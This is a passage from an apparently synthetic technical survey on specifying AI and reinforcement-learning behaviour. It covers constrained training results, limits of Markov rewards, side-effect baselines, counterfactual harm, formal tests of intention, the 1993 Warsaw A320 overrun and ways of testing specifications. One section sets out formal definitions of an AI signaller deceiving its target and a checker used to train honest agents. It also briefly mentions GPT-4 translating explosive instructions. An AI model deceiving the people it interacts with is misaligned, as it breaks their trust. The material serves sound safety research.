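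They prove that restarting in this way preserves a known lower bound on how much each training update improves the policy. But the bound concerns the reward, not the preference, and they note that the procedure behind it doesn't carry over to most practical algorithms.

The experiments combined ε-retrain with two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that try to keep the average number of violations per run below a limit. With and without ε-retrain, this makes eight methods. The researchers trained each one 50 times on four tasks, 1,600 runs in total. The last two columns show the share of training steps on which the limited versions violated their constraint, first without and then with ε-retrain:

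| Task | Preference | Limit | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | at most 0.7402 m/s | 25 | 57% → 4% | 51% → 25% |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | at most 3.2096 m/s | 25 | 33% → 0% | 17% → 0% |
| Power grid | respect operating limits | 350 | 44% → 59% | 58% → 79% |
| Navigation | avoid collisions | 20 | 46% → 44% | 64% → 56% |

ε-retrain helped the running robots a lot and navigation a little, but it increased violations on the power grid. By the end of training, every method with a limit met it. Among these methods, the ones without ε-retrain ended with more reward on the two running tasks, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to their being free to break the constraint while exploring.

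Without limits, ε-retrain reduced violations on the first three tasks. The running robots also earned less reward, which is not a defect because the reward increases with speed and the preference restricts speed. In navigation, both PPO and TRPO earned more reward. PPO also had fewer collisions, while TRPO had about the same number.

### What the verified percentages measure

For navigation, the researchers also used a verifier to calculate average violation rates in three regions:

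| Training method | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% | 0.017% | 0.59% |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% | 0.69% | 0.8% |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014% | 0.67% | 1% |
| PPO with limit | 0.013% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| PPO with limit and ε-retrain | 0.006% | 0% | 0.012% |
| TRPO with limit | 0.00005% | 0.012% | 0.58% |
| TRPO with limit and ε-retrain | 0.0004% | 0.007% | 0.46% |

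ε-retrain did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. It did worse with TRPO in region 3, and with limited TRPO in region 1, where the violation rate was eight times as high. The table in the paper gives no measure of spread, so a difference such as 0.014% against 0.015% may be chance.

The verifier checked a much narrower property than the preference "avoid collisions". Each precondition was one of three boxes that the researchers had selected from those collected during training with ε-retrain. The postcondition required the robot's forward and turning speeds to stay below the lowest values that would cause a collision there. The robot has 22 inputs, and before any merging, a box is 0.025 wide in each. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, such a box contains less than 10⁻³⁵ of all possible inputs. The choice of boxes also favours ε-retrain, because agents trained with it had already practised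 in regions of this kind.

Marzari and colleagues describe the percentages as probabilities of colliding in each region. The percentages are shares of volume, so they equal probabilities only if the robot meets all inputs in the box equally often. The researchers also used a real Turtlebot3 to compare the safest TRPO policy trained with ε-retrain and the safest one trained without it. In several difficult situations, the policy trained with ε-retrain took a longer and safer path, while the other drove straight into an obstacle.

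### Requirements that conflict

Suppose a delivery robot has two requirements:

- If an obstacle is within 0.2 metres ahead, do not choose FORWARD.
- If a vehicle is within a metre behind, choose FORWARD.

When both preconditions are true, no action satisfies both requirements, so no policy can satisfy the specification. Retraining only moves the counterexample from one requirement to the other. The designer can find the conflict before training by searching for an input that meets both preconditions. If the preconditions are boxes, it is enough to check whether their intervals overlap in every input dimension. Checking requirements in pairs can miss a conflict among three, as with the three states that shared an observation but had no action acceptable in all of them.

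Requirements can also conflict when their preconditions share a boundary but don't overlap. Suppose a robot must drive at 0.2 m/s or less if an obstacle is at most 0.5 metres away, and at 0.8 m/s or more if it is further away. A function that jumps at 0.5 metres can satisfy both requirements, but a network whose output speed varies continuously with distance can't. Starting the second requirement at 0.6 metres would let the speed rise between 0.5 and 0.6 metres.

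If the designer ranks the requirements by importance, conflicts can be resolved with a procedure that starts, for each input, with all the actions. It goes through the requirements that apply, from most to least important, and keeps only the actions that meet each one, skipping a requirement if no action would remain. For example, if the requirement about the obstacle ranks above the one about the vehicle, the delivery robot may turn left or right but not drive forward. The result is a set of allowed actions for each input, so priorities between requirements on single actions still produce an ordinary input-output specification.

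### Rulebooks for whole outcomes

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) apply priorities to the outcomes of whole runs. They developed the method at the company nuTonomy for self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority.

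For example, suppose a van blocks a car's lane and a pedestrian is standing beside it. The car has three options:

| Option | Missing distance to the pedestrian | Time outside the lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.4 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the centre line | 0 m | 3 s | 0 s |
| Wait | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |

If the pedestrian comes first, the lane second and the delay last, then waiting is best, crossing the line is second and squeezing past is worst. Swapping the lane and the delay makes crossing the line best. The designer can also leave the order of two rules open. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules in a rulebook may be comparable, equivalent or incomparable. If the lane and the delay are incomparable, waiting and crossing the line both rank above squeezing past, but neither ranks above the other.

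A rulebook measures the size of a violation within each rule, but it cannot trade off violations of different rules by size. If staying in the lane ranks above avoiding delay, the car would wait an hour rather than cross the line for a tenth of a second. A reward can express this trade-off. If the penalty is 1 point per second of delay and 10 points per second outside the lane, a 3-second crossing loses 30 points, so the car crosses only if waiting would take more than 30 seconds. The designer then has to get every number right. If the penalty is 50 points for each metre too close to the pedestrian, squeezing past 0.4 metres too close loses only 20 points and becomes the best option.

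### Limits on cost

A designer can keep such a trade-off away from the most important requirement by giving it a separate cost. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises its reward subject to

E[C(s₀, a₀) + γ · C(s₁, a₁) + γ² · C(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ l.

Here E is the average over runs, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and l is the limit. For a specification, the cost C is 1 when the state meets P and the action breaks Q, and 0 otherwise.

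If l is 0, the policy must never break the specification in any state that it has a chance of visiting, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is. But the limit does not restrict what the policy does in other states. For example, the robot that always turns left at the fork meets this limit, although a verifier that checks every state would reject it for its action at the right-hand stairs. The two tests give the same result if runs can start in any state.

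If l is positive, an agent can commit some violations and still satisfy the constraint. In the navigation experiments, the limit of 20 allows an average of 20 steps with a collision per 500-step run. A policy that collides on 400 steps in one run out of twenty and never in the others also meets this limit. Saying that an agent "satisfies its safety constraint" therefore means little unless the limit is given.

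Designers often avoid a limit of zero because it makes training difficult. The limited versions of PPO and TRPO subtract a penalty λ · (average cost − l) from the objective. They raise λ while the cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below, so an agent well inside its limit eventually has no incentive to reduce violations further. The cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so λ can never decrease. Marzari and colleagues warn that very small limits can produce policies that fail at the task. A limit of zero would be impossible to meet on their power grid, because transmitting power always loses some energy, and these losses count towards the penalties.

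### What a reward can express

Rewards also have limits, even when the designer can choose any numbers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. The paper considers three kinds of preference: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain preferences.

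One of their examples resembles the following case. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it chooses action 1 or action 2. The designer wants it to choose a different action in each room. Write V(1, 2) for the value of choosing 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. Each room contributes separately to the total, so

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2).

If the two acceptable policies on the left both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable policies on the right must too. A reward can't even make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right. For a similar reason, no Markov reward captures "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

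This is the same limit that applies to input-output specifications. If every policy visits every state, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes one of the best actions in each state, so the optimal policies are those that satisfy the specification allowing only these actions. Conversely, for any specification that allows at least one action in every state, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the policies that satisfy the specification optimal.

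Rewards can express more if acceptable policies need only score higher than unacceptable ones, and need not score equally. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the only unacceptable policy is to choose action 2 in both states. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 separates this policy from the other three. This reward expresses "at most one mistake", which no input-output specification can. But a specification can cover what the policy should do in a state it never reaches, while such a state has no effect on the reward.

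| Preference | One input-output specification | One Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never choose action 2 | yes | yes |
| Choose action 2 in at most one room | no | yes, with a threshold |
| Choose a different action in each room | no | no |
| Choose action 1 in a state that no run reaches | yes | no |

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more. They also give an efficient algorithm that uses a complete model of the environment to find a suitable reward or report that none exists. A preference may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

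*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses these counterexamples and treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. Two policies that differ only in a state they never reach produce the same outcomes, so on this view neither can be preferred to the other. The last row of the table is then no longer an objection to rewards, but this view doesn't suit a designer who worries that the robot may someday reach that state.

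*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the example of the two rooms, one reward function could reward action 1 and another action 2, and the designer could accept only policies that get some reward from both.

Adding memory also helps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that linear temporal logic can rank the two mixed policies above the two uniform ones. So can *reward machines*, whose rewards may depend on what has already happened in the run. But when the policy and the environment are both deterministic, each policy produces a single run, and a temporal logic formula is either true or false of it. One formula therefore can't rank three policies as best, second and worst,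 which a Markov reward can do in some environments by rewarding them differently.

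## Side effects, harm and the agent's reasons

Specifications and rewards both judge what an agent does, but some preferences seem to concern what it leaves unchanged, what would have happened without it, or why it acted. Preferences about side effects and harm fit the input-output form only after the designer has built a suitable model of the world and chosen a *baseline*, the situation with which to compare the agent's effects. Preferences about an agent's reasons either require comparing what it does on different inputs or aren't about behaviour at all.

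### "Fetch the cup and change nothing else"

A robot can satisfy the specification "The cup is on the desk" even if it knocks over a vase on the way. Adding "and the vase is intact" protects the vase but not the lamp or the carpet. The designer would have to list everything that must stay the same.

Researchers ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to make programs plan by logical proof. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* credits John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes with first discussing this *frame problem* in 1969. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in a telephone book and then dials it. The rule for looking up a number describes what the person knows afterwards but doesn't mention the telephone, so the program can't prove that the person still has one to dial with. To specify what stays the same, a programmer may need up to one extra rule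 for each pair of an action and a property of the world, or 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. One solution McCarthy and Hayes considered was to list only what each action changes and presume that everything else stays as it was.

Program specifications need the same kind of addition. Hoare's postcondition for division was x = r + y · q and r < y. A program that sets x, r and q to 0 satisfies it for every y above 0, because 0 = 0 + y · 0. The specification also needs a *frame condition*, which requires x and y to keep their original values. Many specification languages let a programmer write this by listing the variables a program may change, which forbids changes to all the others. One line is enough because a program has a known list of variables.

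A designer can write the same condition for a robot, given a model T in which T(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s:

- P(s): true for every state.
- Q(s, a): apart from the positions of the robot and the cup, every property in the model has the same value in T(s, a) as in s.

This is an ordinary pointwise property, so input-output specifications can cover side effects. But nobody has a complete list of a room's properties. The robot can ruin the carpet and still satisfy Q if the model leaves the carpet out. If the model includes the battery, no policy can satisfy Q, because every movement uses some charge.

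### Measuring change against a baseline

Instead of forbidding all change, a designer can penalise the amount of it. One measure uses *reachability*, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines as

R(s; t) = the highest value of E[γᴺ] that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps from state s to state t and γ is a discount, say 0.9. If the robot has pushed a chair aside and can restore the room in three steps, the original state has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the robot has broken a vase, the reachability is 0. A penalty for lost reachability therefore treats the vase as much more serious than the chair, and the designer doesn't have to mention either.

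The designer still has to decide which properties of the state matter, though. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so every action looks equally destructive. The paper also defines a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but the designer then has to choose a measure of similarity, which means deciding which differences matter.

A penalty also needs a baseline, and each obvious choice gives strange results in some cases:

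| Event | Compared with the starting state | Compared with doing nothing from the start | Compared with doing nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person moves a chair while the robot works | penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| The robot catches a falling vase and later drops it | penalty | no penalty | penalty |
| The robot opens a window, and a minute later the wind breaks the vase | penalty | penalty | no penalty when the vase breaks |

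If the robot is penalized for any change from the starting state, it has an incentive to stop people from moving their own furniture. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted, the robot can catch a falling vase and then drop it without penalty, because the vase breaks in that world anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step corrects both problems. But it doesn't penalize the robot for opening a window that lets the wind knock over a vase, because by the time the vase falls, doing nothing would not save it. The designer can fix this by comparing the predicted results a minute after opening the window and after leaving it closed, which requires a model that predicts the wind.

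The step-by-step comparison can be written directly as an input-output specification because its penalty depends only on the current state and the action. The other two baselines can also be written this way if the designer adds the baseline state to the policy's input. This form can't determine which baseline to use.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Definitions of harm face the same choice. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number by comparing the action with a default action chosen in advance:

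expected harm of a = E[max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(outcome under a))],

where U is the person's utility and both outcomes concern the same person in the same circumstances. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel harm to another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Out of 100 patients:

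| | Survive with or without treatment | Survive only if treated | Die with or without treatment | Die only if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients. With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the improvement over the untreated survival rate of 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility, so an agent that only maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments.

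A designer can still forbid treatment 2 with an ordinary specification, such as "For every patient x, choose an action whose expected harm is at most 0.05". This works once a causal model is available, because expected harm is then a function of the input and the action. But the model has to contain more than survival rates. If only patients who would have died untreated can have the allergy, treatment 2 still saves 80 out of 100 but causes no harm. If only patients who would have recovered untreated can have it, the expected harm doubles to 0.2. Nobody can tell these cases apart using only the survival rates from a clinical trial, because the same patient can't be observed both with and without treatment.

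### An objective that becomes harmful

A designer could instead discourage treatment 2 through the reward, which might seem simpler. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each survivor, 0 for a death after treatment 1 and −0.5 for a death after treatment 2. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent correctly chooses treatment 1.

Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 either cures or does nothing. Survival rates stay at 80%, so the scores don't change, and the agent still picks treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining can't correct this, because the reward depends only on which treatment the patient received and whether the patient survived.

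Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some function J of the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent takes a single action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
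- In some context, there are two actions besides the default such that, for any two of the three, the best outcome of one is better for the user than the worst outcome of the other. (This fails if, for example, a patient would rather die treated than recover untreated.)
- The environment may change in how the outcome depends on the context and the action, while J stays the same.

Under these conditions, for every J there is a changed environment in which at least one policy that maximises J is strictly harmful. A harmless policy may also maximise J, as in the original choice between the two treatments.

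By contrast, an agent that maximises U − λ · harm, with λ above 0, never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment. But this objective has the advantage of using the correct causal model of each new environment. Within any one environment, the adjusted utility is a function of the context, action and outcome, so a suitable J exists, but the theorem rules out a single J that works in every environment. A specification that limits expected harm likewise has to be recalculated whenever the mechanism changes, even if the observed survival rates stay the same.

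Taking harm into account can reduce it with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues modelled the drug aripiprazole using data from randomised trials and found that a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

### Disputes about what counts as harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley has called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing the concept. He sees two especially serious problems for the counterfactual account:

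- **Preemption.** Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, so on the simple account she did not harm him.
- **Failing to benefit.** Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the gift, so on the simple account she harmed him.

Richens and colleagues handle the gift by making "no gift" the default action. For the theft, they count only its direct effect on Bob and ignore its effect on Eve. The designer therefore has to choose a default action and decide which effects to count.

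Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if the person's resulting utility is below the default and taking that action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action while holding selected facts at their actual values. For example, if we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal Bob's clubs, Bob would have kept them if Alice had not taken them, so Alice's theft is a cause of his loss. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) builds a numerical account of harm on the same definition of a cause.

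Beckers and colleagues also consider an automated car that swerves into a fence, slightly injuring its driver, to avoid a stationary car. They assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the slight injury and 0 to a collision. If the default is no injury, the swerve harms the driver. But they don't call this *strict* harm if the only alternative was the collision, which is worse. The swerve is strictly harmful if the car could have alerted the driver in time for him to steer clear.

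Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts too many cases as harm. In one of their counterexamples, an officer does not rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second marksman would have shot the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the second marksman did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death.

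The disagreement also affects how the two treatments compare. If survival is the default utility and a patient who dies counts as harmed whenever another option would have saved them, treatment 1 harms 16 patients out of 100, those it fails to cure but treatment 2 would have cured. Treatment 2 also harms 16, so the difference that led doctors to prefer treatment 1 disappears. Comparing each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best available option may suit a doctor who knows how that patient will respond, but Richens and colleagues argue that the risks of a medicine are normally measured against no treatment.

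For a fixed causal model, either definition can determine which actions are acceptable on each input. But neither definition determines the right default, so two designers who both write "Do no harm" may produce different specifications.

### The argument from reasons

An agent's reasons seem to lie further from its actions than harm does. The argument that specifications can't capture them has three premises:

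1. Whether a policy satisfies a specification depends only on which action it takes on each input.
2. Two agents can take the same action on every input and still have different reasons.
3. Some preferences, such as a preference against deception, accept one of these agents and reject the other.

If all three are true, no input-output specification captures such preferences, because any such specification must give both agents the same result. The argument would also rule out relational properties, since they too depend only on the policy's actions.

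The first premise follows from the definition of a specification. The second is less secure than it looks. Suppose one driver brakes for pedestrians and another brakes for speed cameras. In a town with a camera at every crossing where people walk, and nowhere else, they behave identically. But they differ as soon as the two cues come apart:

| Situation | Brakes for pedestrians | Brakes for cameras |
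|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and camera | brakes | brakes |
| Pedestrian, no camera | brakes | drives on |
| Camera, no pedestrian | drives on | brakes |
| Neither | drives on | drives on |

The drivers agree on every input they have met in the town, but not on every possible input. "If there is a pedestrian and no camera, brake" is an ordinary specification, and only the first driver satisfies it. The example therefore supports the weaker premise that tests on familiar inputs may not reveal an agent's reasons.

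A defender of the argument has to say what a reason is. If reasons are dispositions to act differently when the situation changes, comparing the agent's actions on different inputs reveals them. The requirement "Cameras make no difference to braking" compares f(x) with f(x′), where x and x′ differ only in whether there is a camera. Like the fairness requirement for loans, it has no exact pointwise form because it is relational. A designer who knows the right action in every situation can avoid the comparison by specifying the action in all four rows of the table.

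If reasons are more than dispositions, two agents can give the same output for every input and still have different reasons, but a preference between them is then not about behaviour.

### Intention as a willingness to change course

Formal definitions of intention mostly treat reasons as dispositions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) roughly define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if another action, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

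In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect. The same test separates the two drivers when a pedestrian and a camera are both present. The second driver would have no reason to brake if there were certain to be no fine, but would still have one if the pedestrian were certain to be safe.

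The full definition also covers agents with several reasons. Someone may donate to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, when none of these reasons would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good. The set must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

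This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to find in a neural network. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which one fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy for its circumstances and changes policy only when it gains from the change. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

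They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and another on levels where its position varied. Both agents reach the coin when it is at the end. But when the researchers placed the coin directly in front of the first agent, that agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The second agent did change its route.

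The coin is visible on the screen, so the researchers could test each trained policy on new inputs. Some changes aren't visible, such as when a city abolishes fines but leaves the cameras up. A fixed policy that brakes for cameras will keep braking, but an agent that is still learning from fines may stop braking for them. To reveal this disposition, a designer has to compare policies trained under different conditions, and a specification for one fixed policy can't express that comparison.

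Fixing an outcome can also be difficult in practice. Ward and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence changed more than one thing, for example by drawing attention to the text's subject.

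### Deception between a signaller and its target

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions from earlier work by Ward and others that refer only to behaviour. An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. A signaller *deceives* a target about a claim if:

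- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- the signaller does not believe the claim.

In their first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees only this choice and wants to attack if and only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat.

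For a weak signaller, the points are:

| | Target attacks only after a retreat | Target certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

The signaller's behaviour meets all the conditions for deception. If the signaller were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would do better to retreat, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, since the target would have attacked on observing weakness. The signaller defends whatever its type, so it doesn't act on the claim that it is strong and, by this definition, doesn't believe the claim.

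If the target's way of reacting is fixed, a single pair rules out this deception: when weak, retreat. But suppose the target learns how the signaller behaves and responds accordingly. The assembly test then gives a different answer:

| Signaller | When strong | When weak | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | defend | retreat | no |
| h | retreat | defend | no |
| f when strong, h when weak | defend | defend | yes |

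The policy h uses the opposite signals from f, but a target that knows this can still tell the types apart. A policy that follows f when strong and h when weak sends the same signal in both cases, so a weak signaller passes for a strong one. No input-output specification can accept both f and h and reject this combination, but the relational requirement "Act differently when strong and when weak" does.

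Sahbane and colleagues built a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of a game, and used it as a shield during training. In two small games, the resulting agents were honest and performed as well as an honest agent could. The researchers warn that checking every setting may be infeasible for larger problems. The check also requires a model of how the target reacts and what the signaller gains, neither of which is part of the policy.

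None of these tests can distinguish two agents that would act identically however their inputs and training conditions were changed. One might be a network that calculates whether a pedestrian is in danger, and the other a very large table that stores the same answers. To justify preferring the first, a designer would have to examine how each agent produces its actions.

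## How a satisfied specification can miss the intended behaviour

Even when a preference can be written as an input-output specification, a policy can satisfy that specification and still behave in a way nobody wanted. The designer may have written the wrong conditions, relied on a false assumption about the world, or started from a requirement that was never settled.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) offers a way to locate such mistakes. It separates the *machine*, the computer system that engineers build, from the *environment*, the part of the real world relevant to the project (as defined in *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on the paper). Jackson defines a requirement as a condition on the environment in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), and Zave calls the environment "the only thing" that matters for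 requirements. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, which an engineer can build from without knowing anything more about the environment.

Facts about the world have to connect the two. If W stands for these facts, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the designer needs to show that

if W is true and the machine satisfies S, then R is true.

In the crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, R requires the car to stay on the road, W contains the equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, and S is the condition the verifier checks on the network. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 instead of 0.25, W is false, even though the network still satisfies S and the proof contains no error. The same calculation then guarantees only that the car stays within 3.75 units of the centre line, instead of 3, so it can leave the road.

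### The 1993 landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Two braking devices had started about nine seconds late: the ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards.

Using these devices in flight can be disastrous, so the aircraft's computers allowed them only on the ground. The computers inferred this from the landing gear, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

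- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main legs, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The reversers needed the load on both legs.

The specification was therefore "Deploy the devices when the crew select them and these conditions are true". It achieved what people wanted only if the conditions were true whenever the aircraft was on the ground.

At Warsaw, the crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the nose wheel followed three seconds later. The bank and the remaining lift kept the load off the left leg until the 1,525-metre mark. Until then, the wheels didn't meet the speed condition either. The commission believes the tyres were sliding on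 a film of water, probably from the beginning, and a sliding tyre may turn too slowly to meet that condition.

The wheel brakes followed a separate rule and began to work about four seconds after the left leg took the load. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. At its average deceleration, it would have needed about 310 more metres to stop, and it had covered 755 metres while the spoilers and reversers were locked. This suggests the delay mattered but doesn't prove that earlier deployment would have prevented the accident.

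The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the limit of 10 knots, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also listed the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual as influences. The crew had no way to override the lock, and the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

Whether W or R was wrong depends on what "on the ground" means. If it means that the aircraft is rolling along the runway, W was false, because the landing gear signals didn't show this. If it means that both main legs carry weight, W was true, but R was too narrow because it didn't require braking during a one-sided landing. Accepting load on one leg would have released the devices earlier, but would also make deployment in flight more likely. A pedestrian detector involves the same trade-off between misses and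 false alarms.

A proof that the software satisfies S can't reveal this problem, because S is defined only in terms of the signals. Pilots could have pointed out that a crosswind landing often puts one leg down first, and engineers could have simulated one with a tailwind and standing water. Comparing the signals with another sensor would also have helped, since the recorded radio altitude stayed within two feet of zero from the first touchdown, while the landing gear conditions still implied flight.

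Such reviews are easier when the designer has written the assumptions down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. They excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could show them to be false. They found that researchers often describe assumptions about sensors too vaguely and rarely state those about neural networks at all.

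### Testing a specification with bad policies

Even if every fact in W is true, S may fail to guarantee R. A designer can catch many such errors by checking policies whose correct result is obvious.

Take the car from the braking example, travelling at 10 m/s, which has to brake whenever an obstacle is less than 17.35 metres away. A good policy brakes below this distance and drives otherwise. Three deliberately bad policies always drive, always brake, or brake only between 10 and 17.35 metres and drive into anything closer. The first row shows the results the designer wants, and the others show what a verifier would report for six specifications:

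| Specification | Good policy | Always DRIVE | Always BRAKE | Drives on below 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wanted result* | *holds* | *violated* | *violated* | *violated* |
| BRAKE below 17.35 m | holds | violated | holds | violated |
| BRAKE from 10 to 17.35 m | holds | violated | holds | holds |
| BRAKE if the distance is at least 17.35 m and at most 0 m | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| At every distance, leave enough room to stop after this step | violated | violated | violated | violated |
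| DRIVE below 17.35 m | violated | holds | violated | violated |
| BRAKE below 17.35 m, and DRIVE above 50 m | holds | violated | violated | violated |

**An agent can satisfy a specification by doing nothing.** A car that stops and never moves again satisfies the first specification. The last row fixes this by requiring the car to drive when the road is clear. The steel-rolling controller that stalled had also satisfied every condition proved for it.

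**A case is missing.** The second specification omits distances below 10 metres, perhaps because its designer reasoned that a crash is unavoidable at that range. The policy that speeds up just before impact therefore passes. A solver can find such omissions by searching for an input that no precondition covers. Many of these inputs will be harmless, so someone who knows the application has to judge which ones need a rule.

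**The precondition is empty.** In the third specification, the designer has swapped the two bounds. No distance meets both, so every policy passes. The designer can detect this by deleting the postcondition and using a solver to search for any input that meets P. The search is usually fast because it doesn't involve the network. A precondition can also be nearly empty, like the one for distant intruders in the aircraft networks, which covered less than a thousandth of all headings. Counting the recorded inputs that meet P helps to reveal this.

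**The precondition is too broad.** At 5 metres, the car can't stop in time, so no policy satisfies the fourth specification and retraining won't help. The designer can search for an input in P on which every available action breaks Q, then either exclude such inputs or require something achievable, such as braking as hard as possible.

**The condition is reversed.** The fifth specification accepts only policies that drive at every distance where they should brake. This can happen when the designer forgets to negate the postcondition for VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the designer writes the intended behaviour and a program produces the query.

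A designer can easily turn an existing network into a policy that always takes the same action by setting the last layer's weights to zero and choosing the constant terms so that the network always chooses the desired action. For more varied tests, the designer can change a good policy's action in one small region at a time. If the specification still holds after a change that should matter, it is too weak in that region. These tests find only the errors that some altered policy exposes, and none of them checks whether W is true.

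### A lock controller and an unsettled requirement

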